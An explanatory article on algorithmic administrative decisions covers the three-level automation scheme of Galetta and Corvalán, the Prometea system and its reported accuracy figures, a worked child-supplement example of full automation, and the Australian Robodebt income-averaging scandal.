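# Three Levels of Automation in Algorithmic Administrative Decisions: Full Automation, Automation with Human Intervention, and Automation Combined with Prediction

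## Administrative decisions, discretion and the two kinds of software

Public authorities in many countries use software to decide individual cases, such as whether a family receives a housing benefit, how much tax a person owes, whether a driver must pay a fine, or which school a teacher goes to. Lawyers call the results automated or algorithmic administrative decisions. Some of this software applies rules that people wrote beforehand, and some estimates an answer from past cases. An official checks the output only some of the time. In 2019 the legal scholars Diana-Urania Galetta and Juan Gustavo Corvalán sorted these uses into three levels: complete automation, automation with human intervention, and automation combined with prediction. Their scheme rests on legal ideas much older than the software, above all that the law leaves an authority more choice in some decisions than in others.

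An administrative decision is a binding act by which a public authority settles an individual case. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980), addressed to its member governments, uses a similar definition: an individual measure taken in the exercise of public power that directly affects someone's rights, liberties or interests. A parking fine is an administrative decision, but the town's parking regulations are not, because they don't settle an individual case. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law, gives building permits, school places, public housing, tax matters and passports as examples. The handbook excludes court judgments and purely internal organisational matters, and it treats the steps that carry out a decision, such as collecting a fine, as execution rather than further decisions.

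### The stages of a procedure

A procedure opens when a person applies for something or when the authority acts on its own initiative. People have a right to ask for a decision. Under an earlier edition of the handbook, the Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2018), an authority should not automatically reject an application because it came on the wrong form, and officials should help the applicant fill in the right one. Even an online portal that accepts only certain entries makes it harder for officials to give this help.

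Next the authority finds out the facts. In Germany it must do so on its own initiative, a rule that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG)* counts among the basic principles of German procedure. Then, before deciding against someone's interests, the authority tells that person the facts, evidence and legal basis it intends to rely on, and hears their response in writing or at a meeting. If a program cannot take in such a response, the Council of Europe wants the authority to offer another channel. Since 1976, however, German law has let authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions with the help of automatic devices. In *Germany*, a chapter of a comparative study, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) think lawmakers should now revise this exception.

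The authority then decides, gives its reasons and notifies the person. The reasons must set out the legal and factual grounds, and an unfavourable decision must also explain how and by when the person can challenge it. In most legal systems, a decision that never reached the person is valid but has no legal effect on them. If the authority used software, the Council of Europe says the reasons should explain the logic of the decision in the particular case, not only how the algorithm works in general.

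The last stage is review, in which the person can usually ask the authority to reconsider its decision and then go to an independent court. The court often checks only whether the decision was lawful, while the authority can also reconsider whether it was a good one. Where courts cannot replace a discretionary decision with their own, only the authority can correct one that is lawful but poor. The amount of discretion in a decision therefore also affects how much a court can correct.

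These guarantees still apply to automated decisions, at least on paper. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compared legal systems in Europe, the United States and China and found none in which using an algorithm frees an authority from its duty of transparency. China's 2021 data protection law formally grants access to information, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had obtained information about a public authority's algorithm through the courts.

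### Bound decisions, discretion and the margin of assessment

Under many rules of administrative law, an authority must or may take a certain action if certain conditions hold. The authority can have a choice in deciding whether the conditions hold or what to do when they do.

A bound decision leaves the authority no discretion, because the law fixes its content once the authority has established the facts. Suppose a camera records a car at 135 km/h where the limit is 120, and the regulations set a single fine for driving 15 km/h too fast. The authority has to impose that fine, and any two officials with the same file should reach the same result. The facts may still be in dispute, since the driver may object that the camera was faulty or that someone else was at the wheel. Somebody has to weigh that evidence before the authority can impose the fine.

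Discretion is a legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes by weighing interests. For example, a city with money for one project may lawfully choose a playground, a library extension or a cycle path if all three meet the conditions for funding. Legislators grant this power partly because they cannot foresee every situation (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, 2021). According to the Council of Europe's 1980 recommendation, an authority exercising discretion must pursue only the purpose for which it holds the power, consider only relevant factors, avoid unfair discrimination, and balance the harm to the person against the aim. It must also apply its general guidelines consistently while taking account of the circumstances of each case. This last duty is hard to meet with software, because a program can easily be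 consistent but responds only to the circumstances its designers provided for.

A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a case meets a vague or technical legal condition. For example, a planning rule may allow a new house only if it "fits its surroundings". The official looks at the height, the roof, the materials and the rest of the street, and a competent colleague might disagree with the official's judgment. But if the house fits and the other conditions hold, the owner has a right to the permit, so the official must grant it.

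German law distinguishes discretion (*Ermessen*) from margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Its provision on fully automated decisions, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, names the two separately and permits neither. What Italian lawyers call technical discretion is similar to the margin of assessment. Other countries make the distinction less sharply. Mitrou and colleagues note that some European courts also speak of discretion when a rule requires an authority to assess complicated facts or forecast future developments. A ban on automating "discretionary" decisions can therefore cover more in one country than in another.

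A single procedure can contain all three. Suppose a town offers grants for restoring old shopfronts. The building must date from before 1950 and the application must arrive by 31 March, which a register and a time stamp can confirm. The new design must suit the street, which takes judgment. Forty applications pass but the budget covers only fifteen, so the town picks the ones it thinks will do most for the centre. Each winner then receives 40 per cent of the invoiced costs. The grant as a whole is discretionary, yet the town could automate the date checks and the final calculation without giving up any discretion.

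Some courts and scholars doubt that the old division between bound and discretionary acts still works. Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, questioned it in a 2019 judgment that Risso (2022) quotes at length in *L'automazione nelle relazioni di diritto pubblico*. The judges reasoned that every use of public power involves at least establishing some facts and checking the choice against the law's purposes. Ferrari Zumbini would replace the division with one between human, automated and hybrid decisions. The judges' reasoning is a good argument against classifying whole decisions as bound or discretionary, but a weaker one against classifying the steps within a decision, because a step such as checking whether an application arrived by 31 March leaves nothing to choose.

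### Rule-based systems and machine learning

An algorithm is a finite series of well-defined steps that leads from given data to a result. *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms* (Primerano, 2026) distinguishes an algorithm from a program, which is the algorithm written in a language that a computer can execute. A clerk working through a printed tax table also follows an algorithm. The origin of the steps is what matters for administrative law.

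In a rule-based system, people write the rules. Suppose a regulation grants a monthly benefit of 600 euros, less half of any income above 1,000 euros. A programmer turns that rule into a formula. For an applicant who earns 1,400 euros, the computer halves the 400 euros above the threshold and subtracts the resulting 200 from 600, leaving a benefit of 400 euros. The same input always gives the same output. Anyone who doubts the figure can redo the calculation by hand and trace each step to the wording of the regulation.

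The formula can fail in cases nobody anticipated. If an employer pays two months' wages late in a single payment, the formula treats the applicant's income as having doubled that month, unless someone wrote an exception. Vague wording is also a problem, because the programmer must choose one interpretation before the first application arrives, and the software then applies it to every case.

Machine learning software instead derives a statistical model from past data. In supervised learning, the most common form, an authority that wants to detect benefit fraud might start with 50,000 closed files, each labelled to show whether investigators found fraud. A training algorithm gives numerical weights to features of the files, such as changes of address or sudden drops in income, and adjusts the weights until the model's results match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test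 the model on files they held back. After that, the model gives each new application a score, such as 0.08 or 0.71. It might count three changes of address in a year against an applicant because frequent moves and fraud went together in the old files, even though no legislator decided that it should and the link may have no causal basis. A large model has so many interacting weights that even its developers may be unable to explain a particular score.

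Mitrou and colleagues also point out that written rules give the same outcome for the same data, while a system that keeps learning can treat an identical case differently a year later. This is true of systems that somebody keeps retraining, but a model that the authority has stopped updating will usually be as repeatable as a formula. Repeatability alone therefore does not show that people wrote the rule or that it has a basis in law.

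The Council of Europe warns that a result can be unfair even when the algorithm and the data are correct, because the past practice recorded in the data was unfair. For example, if inspectors used to watch one group more closely, that group appears more often in the files. Past data can also become a poor guide when laws change. Mitrou and colleagues mention a public body that piloted an AI tool to help its staff decide on housing benefits, then abandoned it because frequent changes in legislation had made it impossible to estimate applicants' income in advance.

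The label "artificial intelligence" does little to distinguish the two kinds of software. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 limits the term to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and Primerano stresses that an automated administrative decision need not involve AI at all. Wolswinkel's *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI* (2022), prepared for the Council of Europe, uses a much broader definition that includes even a simple decision tree, so the same benefits calculator can count as AI in one document but not in another.

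### From the electronic document to the computed decision

Risso distinguishes three uses of computers in administrative decisions. An official may use the computer as a typewriter or a database, the authority may issue the decision as a digital document, or the computer may work out the content by connecting data and rules without human input. The technology determines what the person gets only in the third case. The administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, made the same distinction in 2017 and added that a computed decision can reach the citizen on paper. German legislation recognised the electronic format in 2002, which, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note, implied nothing about how the authority had reached its decision. It introduced fully automated decisions at federal level only in 2017.

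Software can also help with the content of a decision and still leave the decision to an official. A speed camera may simply measure the speed, so that an official works out the rest, or it may be part of a system that proposes a fine for an official to approve. The system may also issue and post the fine itself. Wolswinkel calls software supportive when it contributes to a decision and determinative when the decision rests on it alone. Rule-based and learned software can each be used in both ways. A rule-based calculator may only inform an official's decision, and a learned score may trigger a refusal without human review. According to *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, most applications still primarily inform decisions, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities have barely used fully automated systems.

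This distinction is hard to apply. An official who has two minutes per file, or who lacks the expertise to question a score, may approve whatever appears on the screen, and Wolswinkel concedes that supportive systems can then become determinative in practice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this more likely. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the problem in a private-sector case about the German credit agency Schufa. Although Schufa only supplied scores and banks decided on the loans, the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision where it significantly determines a bank's refusal. This protects people when human approval is only a formality. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator on the judgment who sees a drawback in this approach, because the machine's influence on a human can be difficult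 to prove, whereas whether a human took part is a fairly objective test.

European institutions disagree on how far authorities may automate discretionary decisions. The Council of Europe advises authorities to generally avoid full automation where they have discretion. Italy's Council of State, in the 2019 judgment that Risso quotes, saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions. It therefore remains open how much of a decision an authority may leave to software, and on what conditions.

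## The three-level classification and the Prometea system

Galetta and Corvalán (2019) set out the three levels in *Intelligenza Artificiale per una Pubblica Amministrazione 4.0?*, as part of a wider argument about what artificial intelligence could do for public offices. Galetta teaches administrative law in Milan. Corvalán, who wrote the part on the levels, was then a deputy attorney general of the city of Buenos Aires. He took his examples from Prometea, a system his office had developed with the University of Buenos Aires. He therefore knew the software well, but most of the published figures about it come from him or his colleagues.

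### What each level covers

Corvalán thinks people use the phrase "automated public decisions" for very different things. These range from data handling that is easy to standardise to factual investigations so complex that automating them is difficult or impossible. He therefore distinguishes "at least" three levels of automation.

In full automation, a rule-based system connects data with a document and generates the document without human intervention. In Corvalán's example, Prometea checks whether a case file that reaches the prosecutor's office contains all the papers the office needs to examine it. If something essential is missing, Prometea assigns the file a template called "no autosuficiencia" (roughly, "not self-sufficient"), which states that the file lacks those papers.

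The example does not quite fit the definition. When Corvalán wrote, an official still had to enter the case number and answer some questions before Prometea could produce the document. He acknowledges this and calls the official's part very small and simple. He expects that part to disappear once all the documents are digital and the computer systems can exchange them, because the check could then start automatically whenever a file arrived. His only example of full automation was therefore partly a forecast. The example also concerns a preliminary step, since finding that papers are missing delays a case but does not decide it.

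In automation with human intervention, a person has to interact with the system to complete the document. According to Corvalán, parts of the document may need constant updating that nobody can automate. Having someone put questions to the system along the way may also help with later stages of the procedure, even if it adds seconds or minutes. He does not count designing and training the system as human intervention, since people always have to do that. Otherwise, no software would count as fully automated, because somebody has to write the rules of even the simplest benefits calculator.

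Automation combined with prediction adds machine learning. Its predictions can be based on past decisions and on figures such as inflation or the price of the dollar. Corvalán thinks the technique could be very useful for administrative decisions if the legal framework is clear and simple, the authority's past decisions show clear trends, and the case law is fairly stable.

These conditions are close to those for a bound decision. Where the law is clear and the courts are consistent, a competent official with the file could usually work out the answer without a prediction. The software would then mainly save the time people spend reading files and drafting documents. Corvalán does not recommend prediction for hard cases in which the law leaves the outcome open.

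### Ordered data and decision trees

All three levels depend on what Corvalán calls data governance. An authority has to put its data in order, divide it into usable units and record how the units relate before a program can connect, for example, an applicant's date of birth with the paragraph on age limits. Galetta argues that this preparation costs more than the software. Offices have to turn paper into searchable files, make their systems compatible, train staff and sometimes reorganise departments. In Argentina, a government decree of August 2018 barred authorities from demanding paper documents and required them to digitise any that people handed in anyway.

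The route from data to document takes the form of a decision tree, a diagram of rules that sets out one condition after another. Corvalán lists three steps for building one:

1. Identify the topic of the decision.
2. Identify the factual variables within that topic.
3. Identify the possible answers for each variable.

Suppose a town wants to automate decisions on residents' parking permits. The topic is whether an applicant gets a permit. The variables could be where the applicant lives, who owns the car, and whether the household already has a permit. For ownership, the possible answers might be the applicant, an employer or a leasing company.

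The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because the tree must cover every possible scenario in advance. If the designers forget about cars that two neighbours own together, the tree has no branch for them, and an official must either force the case into one of the other answers or take it out of the system. The designers must also decide whether a student who spends weekdays in the zone and weekends with her parents "lives" there.

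Prometea combines prediction with such a tree, although the need for one is less obvious when a learned model derives its patterns from past cases. Corvalán and Palumbo explain in *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo* that the user enters a file number, receives a proposed solution within seconds, and then answers a series of questions until the legal document is complete. The proposed solution is the predicted outcome, and the user's answers fill in what the text still lacks. Even Prometea's predictions therefore involve a person in each case, as automation with human intervention does.

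### Prometea at the prosecutor's office

Corvalán's office deals with administrative and tax litigation and writes legal opinions for judges on matters such as housing claims. According to Apolitical's *Prometea*, an article for public servants, the office handled about 130 cases a month before a team under Corvalán built the system in 2017. Staff spent much of their time drafting opinions in cases whose outcome was already clear.

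Prometea answers spoken or typed requests, looks up laws and earlier decisions, calculates deadlines, fills in templates and sorts documents by content. To make a prediction, it compares a new case with old ones and proposes the solution used in those that match. Users work on a single screen instead of copying data from one window to another.

Prometea's developers did not expect it to take over the whole office. Corvalán and Palumbo divided the office's work into 169 tasks and judged that software could do 54 of them, about a third, completely and 41 in part. The other 74 required skills such as critical thinking or solving problems under great uncertainty. The fully automatable tasks may take up much more or much less than a third of the office's working hours, because the count includes tasks of any length equally.

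An opinion from this office is not an administrative decision either, because the judge decides the case. *When Does Automation in Government Thrive or Flounder?* (Estevez, Janowski and Roseth, 2024) reports that prosecutors read and amend Prometea's drafts before the judge receives them. Prometea's results are therefore weak evidence about software that refuses a benefit or imposes a fine on its own.

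### What the reported figures measure

Galetta and Corvalán report an average success rate of 96 per cent for Prometea's predictions. Corvalán (2020), in *Prometea*, links the figure to cases on the rights to housing, education and work. He adds that the system reaches a solution in under 20 seconds, which a person then checks. Neither text states the number of cases, how the office selected them or what counted as a success. If a prediction counted as successful whenever the official accepted it, automation bias could have raised the rate. The rate also depends on how varied the cases were. If the office recommends the same outcome in nearly all housing cases of a certain kind, a program that always recommended that outcome would also have a high success rate.

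Corvalán's tests on traffic accidents show how much this can matter, because there he does report how common each outcome was. Prometea had to predict whether the causal link between an event and the damage was intact or broken, for instance because the victim was at fault. If the link is broken, the victim can lose the right to compensation. In one four-minute test, Prometea was right in 17 of 18 cases. Two of the 17 were files it correctly passed to a person because they did not concern traffic accidents. In the other 15, it predicted an intact link. A program that always predicted an intact link would have got the same 15 right, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether Prometea can recognise a broken one.

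After lawyers and programmers refined the system's keywords, a larger test produced 83 correct predictions out of 86, or 96.5 per cent. Corvalán does not say whether they kept these 86 judgments separate from the ones they used to refine the keywords. The team then tried 258 judgments from the city of Buenos Aires, and the rate fell to 73.3 per cent. In Corvalán's survey of the city's cases, the link was intact 90.7 per cent of the time. If the 258 judgments were typical, someone who answered "intact" every time would have been right far more often than Prometea.

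Corvalán considers the result very positive because the team had not trained the system on judgments from the city, although the same article lists the city among the main sources of the training material. He expects further training to bring the rate above 90 per cent, which would still be roughly what the constant answer achieves. The 96 per cent for housing, education and work is for a different task, so this result does not refute it, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common outcome occurs.

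The other well-known figures concern public purchasing. The team trained Prometea to prepare the file that opens a tender, such as one for computers. The file contains general conditions, specific conditions and a draft of the administrative act that approves them and invites bids. Prometea completed it in four minutes, through spoken questions and answers on one screen. Galetta and Corvalán compare this with the city's usual fully digital process, which took an average of 29 working days, 670 clicks and about 60 open windows, and a lot of copying and pasting.

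The clicks and windows are a fair measure of tedium, but the two times measure different things. It takes four minutes to generate the documents, while the 29 working days are the time it took to start a tender. That period would normally include waiting for colleagues, information and approvals, which faster drafting doesn't remove. Corvalán's 2020 article has a more useful comparison, in which Prometea writes the tender specifications in one minute and a person needs two hours. That makes Prometea 120 times faster, whereas the earlier figures imply a factor of almost 3,500, assuming eight-hour days. Neither comparison includes the time an official needs to check the draft, and neither shows whether the tenders attracted better bids or fewer legal challenges.

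A similar problem affects a project for Colombia's Constitutional Court. Corvalán and Palumbo report that the software found 32 priority cases among 2,016 judgments in under two minutes, a task they estimate would take a person 96 working days. But the developers had trained it on those same judgments, and Corvalán and Palumbo do not say how many urgent cases it missed. The reported use closest to ordinary administrative decisions is in the city's civil registry, which corrects about 6,000 records a year. Corvalán says this work used to take eight months and now takes two, but he does not explain how much of it an official still does.

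Later accounts add figures but do little to test the earlier ones. Estevez and colleagues, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, state that the time for opinions fell from 174 days to 38 in cases about housing for people with disabilities, and from 190 to 42 in cases involving third parties. The office's monthly cases rose from 116 to 528. Corvalán also mentions 174 days, but as the time needed to write 1,000 housing opinions, which Prometea cut to 45 days. Readers could easily mistake the 174 days for one person's wait.

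Estevez and colleagues thank Corvalán among the officials whose insights helped them develop their case studies, so their evaluation may not be independent. They also mention that the office reviewed and redesigned its procedures before automating them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from simpler procedures rather than from the software. Still, given the large rise in monthly cases, Prometea plausibly saved the office a lot of routine work. The figures don't show whether the opinions became better or worse. It is also unclear whether the office still uses the system, because Estevez and colleagues describe it in the present tense but their report dates from 2024.

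### "Reduced" and "strict" human intervention

Corvalán consistently calls the human intervention at the middle level "reduced" in his 2019 Italian article, his 2020 English article and his Spanish article with Palumbo. In some restatements of the scheme, it is called "strict" instead, which can mean two quite different things.

"Strict" can mean that a person does only what is strictly necessary. The official supplies whatever the software lacks, and the authority should reduce this contribution as its data improve. But "strict" can also mean that the law strictly requires a person as a safeguard. The official must then stay even if the software could finish alone, so that someone can notice a mistake and change the result.

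A human step that fills a technical gap may look the same on screen as one that serves as a safeguard. For example, an official might confirm an applicant's address before a program issues a parking permit. If she does this because the town cannot yet connect the program to its population register, the town can drop her step once the connection works. If she is there as a safeguard, her step is still needed after that, and she must have enough time, information and authority to refuse the permit.

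Estevez and colleagues describe national practices that illustrate the difference. Norway's child benefit system stops when a condition in the rules fails, and a case handler checks that single condition before the system continues. In Estonia, according to a 2020 account, a person made the final decision because the government did not want to rely on systems that could not guarantee a correct answer every time.

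Corvalán clearly has the minimal kind in mind. He would involve a person where automation is not possible or interaction is convenient, and he never suggests that the person is there to protect the citizen. In the 2020 article, people interact with the system to "complete or add value to" a document. He and Palumbo use the phrase "reduced human intervention" for Prometea's checks on deadlines and procedural documents, though these checks closely resemble the one he uses as an example of full automation. The boundary between the two levels was evidently loose in his usage and depended on the quality of the office's data.

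The idea of a required safeguard comes from another debate, which Previti discusses in *Regulation Issues of Algorithmic Administrative Decisions*. In a 2019 judgment, Italy's Council of State drew on European data protection law, which the judges interpreted as requiring an authority to confirm or revise what the software proposes. Previti objects that checking every result would lose much of the efficiency for which the authority automated the procedure. This concern is reasonable for large numbers of simple calculations, but it carries less weight where someone could lose their home because of a mistake.

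The label "reduced" also does not specify how much influence the person has. It covers an official who answers a single question on which the whole case depends. It could equally cover an official who makes the final decision using a system whose output is decisive, a kind of system that Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) include in their subject.

### The official who must always supervise

Galetta and Corvalán introduce a safeguard separately from the three levels. In a part they wrote together, they say the first and most important principle of automation in the public sector is that a human official must always supervise the results. An algorithm cannot replace the official responsible for the procedure, whom Italian law has required since 1990. This official may use AI to establish the facts faster and more accurately, but must still verify the findings and connect them with the final decision.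 If something goes wrong, legal responsibility falls on the person who holds the competent office, as it would without software.

Galetta goes further in a part she wrote alone. She considers AI acceptable mainly for investigating the facts, which is essentially internal work, rather than for issuing decisions that affect people outside the authority.

This seems to leave no room for a level with no person in it, because an official who verifies the results of a procedure is taking part in it. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat the levels as a classification of documents and steps rather than of whole decisions. This fits Corvalán's definition well, since it concerns how a system generates a document. On this interpretation, Galetta and Corvalán accept full automation of a step but reject it for a whole decision. For example, a program could check every incoming file for missing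 papers without any help, and an official would still decide the case later.

However, an automatic step can sometimes end a case. Suppose a program wrongly finds an application incomplete and sends the applicant a letter with a deadline. If the applicant gives up or never opens the letter, the case may close before any official has looked at it, so supervision at the end of the procedure would not catch the error.

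Another possibility is to supervise the system instead of each result. Previti uses a distinction drawn by a group of experts appointed by the European Commission. A "human in the loop" can intervene in every decision cycle, while a "human on the loop" takes part in designing the system and then monitors how it operates. For the simplest automated decisions, Previti suggests checking the system when the programmers finish the design and at regular intervals afterwards. The system could then issue a parking permit without anyone seeing the application. This is more practical than checking everything, but Galetta and Corvalán want the responsible official to verify results, and where citizens' rights are at stake they want someone to validate the intermediate results as well.

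Galetta herself notes a practice that is hard to reconcile with the principle. In 2018 the administrative court for Lazio held, in cases about an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools, that software must never replace an official's investigation. Galetta observes that nobody applies this reasoning to speeding fines, which Italian officials set almost automatically from the readings of roadside devices. She regards the enormous number of lawsuits over these fines as proof that people find decisions harder to accept without a human element. This is weak evidence, since drivers also have a financial reason to contest a fine, whether or not a human imposed it.

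Her article ends by leaving open whether legal rules designed for human officials can work for machines. She is thinking mainly of the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which obliges authorities to give reasons for their decisions. That duty is harder to meet with a learned model than with a rule-based system, whose steps an official can trace.

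## Full automation: from a legal rule to a decision without an official

Prometea's check for missing papers only prepares a case for an official, but some authorities let software decide the case itself. Spanish law calls this an automated administrative action. The Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) quotes the statutory definition: an act that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, with no public employee directly intervening. Countries differ on when they allow this, but the technique is much the same everywhere.

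### From the application to the letter

An invented child supplement can show the steps. Suppose the law contains three rules:

- The applicant must live in the country, with at least one child under 18 registered at the same address.
- The household's income in the last tax year must be no higher than 24,000 euros plus 3,000 euros for each such child.
- The supplement is 90 euros a month for each of the first two children and 120 euros for every further child.

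The procedure usually starts with an application, but it can also start with an event in a register, such as a birth, or on a set date, such as the start of a tax year. This trigger gives the program an identity number and a reference date. The program needs the date to work out, for example, whether a child is still under 18.

The program then queries the population register for the people at the applicant's address and their dates of birth, and the tax authority for the household's income. It stores each answer as the value of a variable, such as "children: 3" or "income: 31,500". The applicant has to supply only information that no register contains.

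Next, the program tests the conditions in a fixed order. It checks residence first, because someone who lives abroad fails whatever their income, so the program can skip their tax data. It must count the children before testing the income, because the income limit depends on the number of children. If the applicant meets every condition, the program calculates the amount.

Ana and Marko both apply on the same day:

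| Step | Ana | Marko |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the country | Yes | Yes |
| Children under 18 at the address | 3 (aged 4, 9 and 15) | 1 (aged 12) |
| Income limit | 24,000 + 3 × 3,000 = 33,000 euros | 24,000 + 3,000 = 27,000 euros |
| Household income | 31,500 euros | 27,400 euros |
| Outcome | Granted | Refused |
| Monthly amount | 90 + 90 + 120 = 300 euros | None |

Marko also has a 19-year-old daughter who lives with him and goes to university. If the law counted students, his limit would be 30,000 euros and he would get 180 euros a month. The law doesn't count them, so an official would also have to refuse him.

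The program can assemble the reasons from the branch it took. Each branch has a prepared text with gaps for the figures. Marko's letter would give his household's income (27,400 euros), the limit for a household with one child under 18 (27,000 euros), the provision that sets that limit, and how he can challenge the refusal. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built a more general version of this for school admissions in the Madrid region. Their program returns each conclusion with the chain of rules and facts that led to it, in ordinary language. A system that stores only the word "refused" discards this information.

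Finally, the system sends each decision to the applicant's electronic mailbox or prints a letter, without an official having seen either file. It passes Ana's 300 euros to the payment system, and Marko's time limit for a challenge starts to run.

An authority can also automate only favourable decisions and pass the case to an official when a condition fails, as Norway's child benefit system does. Ana would still get her money at once, but an official would look at Marko's case before any refusal. This protects people from wrongful refusals but not from wrongful grants, which the authority may later try to recover as debts.

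### Data, testable conditions and correct code

Even a program without errors gives a wrong result if its data are out of date. Suppose Marko's partner had a baby two weeks before he applied, and the birth is not yet in the register. He now has two children under 18 and should get 180 euros a month, but the program still counts one child and refuses his application. If he had instead lost his job since the last tax year, the refusal would be correct even with newer data, because the law, perhaps harshly, uses last year's income.

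A program needs a separate outcome for cases with missing data. If a household's tax return has not arrived, a poorly designed program might treat the empty field as an income of zero and grant the supplement, or treat it as a failed condition and refuse the application. A safer program would report that the case cannot be decided, and someone would then ask the applicant for documents.

A machine must also be able to test the conditions. Arias and colleagues point out that even where the authority has no choice, somebody usually has to interpret the rules, and much of the relevant evidence is not directly available as data. As an exception, they mention checking whether a university teacher has completed five years of service. The Madrid school rules contain both kinds of condition. A register can show whether a pupil has a sibling at the school, but the rules on school districts make an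 exception for *force majeure* (roughly, an unforeseeable event outside anyone's control), and nobody can list such events in advance.

Lawmakers can make a condition testable by replacing the real circumstance with something that a register records. The child supplement, for example, uses a child's registered address instead of asking where the child actually lives. A child who spends alternate weeks with each of two separated parents then counts for only one of them. Such a substitution can also change how many people qualify for a benefit, as in an Australian reform unrelated to full automation. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) report in *Automated States* that Australia's disability pension originally depended on a person's actual incapacity for work. In the 1990s, the government replaced this condition with minimum scores in tables of impairments. Together with related changes, this significantly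 reduced the number of people who qualified.

Somebody has to translate the rules into code correctly, and even small slips can cause errors. If the programmer writes "lower than" instead of "no higher than", the program refuses a household with three children whose income is exactly at the limit of 33,000 euros. If parliament raises the limit from January but the updated program goes live in March, applicants get decisions under the old law for two months.

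Alternative conditions are especially easy to get wrong. Arias and colleagues treat lists of alternatives as one of the basic patterns in legal texts. For example, a pupil may qualify by meeting any one of several conditions. Suppose the child supplement also went to every household with a disabled child, whatever its income. A program that tests income first and immediately refuses households that fail would never check for disability, so it would treat the income condition as required rather than as one of two alternatives.

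A rule-based system applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. An official who misreads a provision gets their own cases wrong, but colleagues who read it correctly will decide similar cases differently, so someone may notice. If the mistake is in the program, every matching case is decided the same way, so comparing the decisions with each other won't reveal it, and someone has to compare them with the law.

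Developers can do part of this before launch. They invent applicants, ask lawyers to work out the right result for each by hand, and check whether the program gives the same result. The most useful cases fall just on either side of a threshold, such as incomes of 33,000 and 33,001 euros for a family with three children. But if the lawyers share the programmer's misunderstanding of the rule, they will reach the same wrong answer and the test will miss the error.

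### Robodebt

Australia's social security agency, Centrelink, used computers for many years before the Robodebt scandal. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute's volume, the early systems produced considerable savings and prevented some serious errors while the agency was losing experienced staff. The trouble began with Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal for the scheme and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme began that year as a pilot and covered benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with tax office data, and relied heavily on income averaging.

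Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. The tax data, however, typically covered a whole year. Income averaging divided the annual total equally among the 26 fortnights.

Suppose a claimant, Leah, works for the first half of the year and earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above 100. Leah was therefore due the full 600 dollars each fortnight, or 7,800 dollars in total, and she owes nothing.

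Averaging gives a different answer:

1. Leah's annual income is 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 dollars.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is 1,000 dollars each, including the 13 in which she had no job.
3. An income of 1,000 dollars reduces the benefit by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 dollars, which leaves 150.
4. Centrelink paid her 600 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, so she appears to owe 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars.

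The mistake is the assumption that Leah earned her money evenly over the year; the annual total and the arithmetic are correct. A few payslips would have shown that she had stopped working. Averaging gives the right result for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, so testing it on them would not have revealed the problem. It tends to produce debts rather than refunds for people with irregular work, because people claim benefits when they are earning less than usual.

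Published totals for the Robodebt scheme measure different things. *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, in the trade publication Mortgage Business, reports that the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, roughly 4,000 dollars each. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, about 2,000 dollars each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the government that took office after the scheme had ended, gives the highest number of victims, more than 500,000. According to the broadcaster SBS, many of the debts were completely false.

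The Federal Court found the averaging method unlawful in 2019. The following year the government settled with the victims for 1.2 billion dollars, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement, he called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He said the failure should have been obvious to the senior public servants in charge and, at different points, to the minister responsible.

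The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and published its report on 7 July 2023. According to the financial regulator APRA (2024), the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the rules for calculating income in the Social Security Act. The report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes described averaging without other evidence as a "patently unreliable methodology" and found it remarkable how little interest there had been in ensuring the scheme was lawful. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), a sealed chapter recommended referring several people for civil or criminal prosecution.

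Robodebt's error was in its design rather than its programming. The people who designed the scheme chose a calculation that the law did not allow, and the inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about its legality. Checking that the code correctly divided by 26, as the department had instructed, would not have exposed the problem, because the instructions were wrong.

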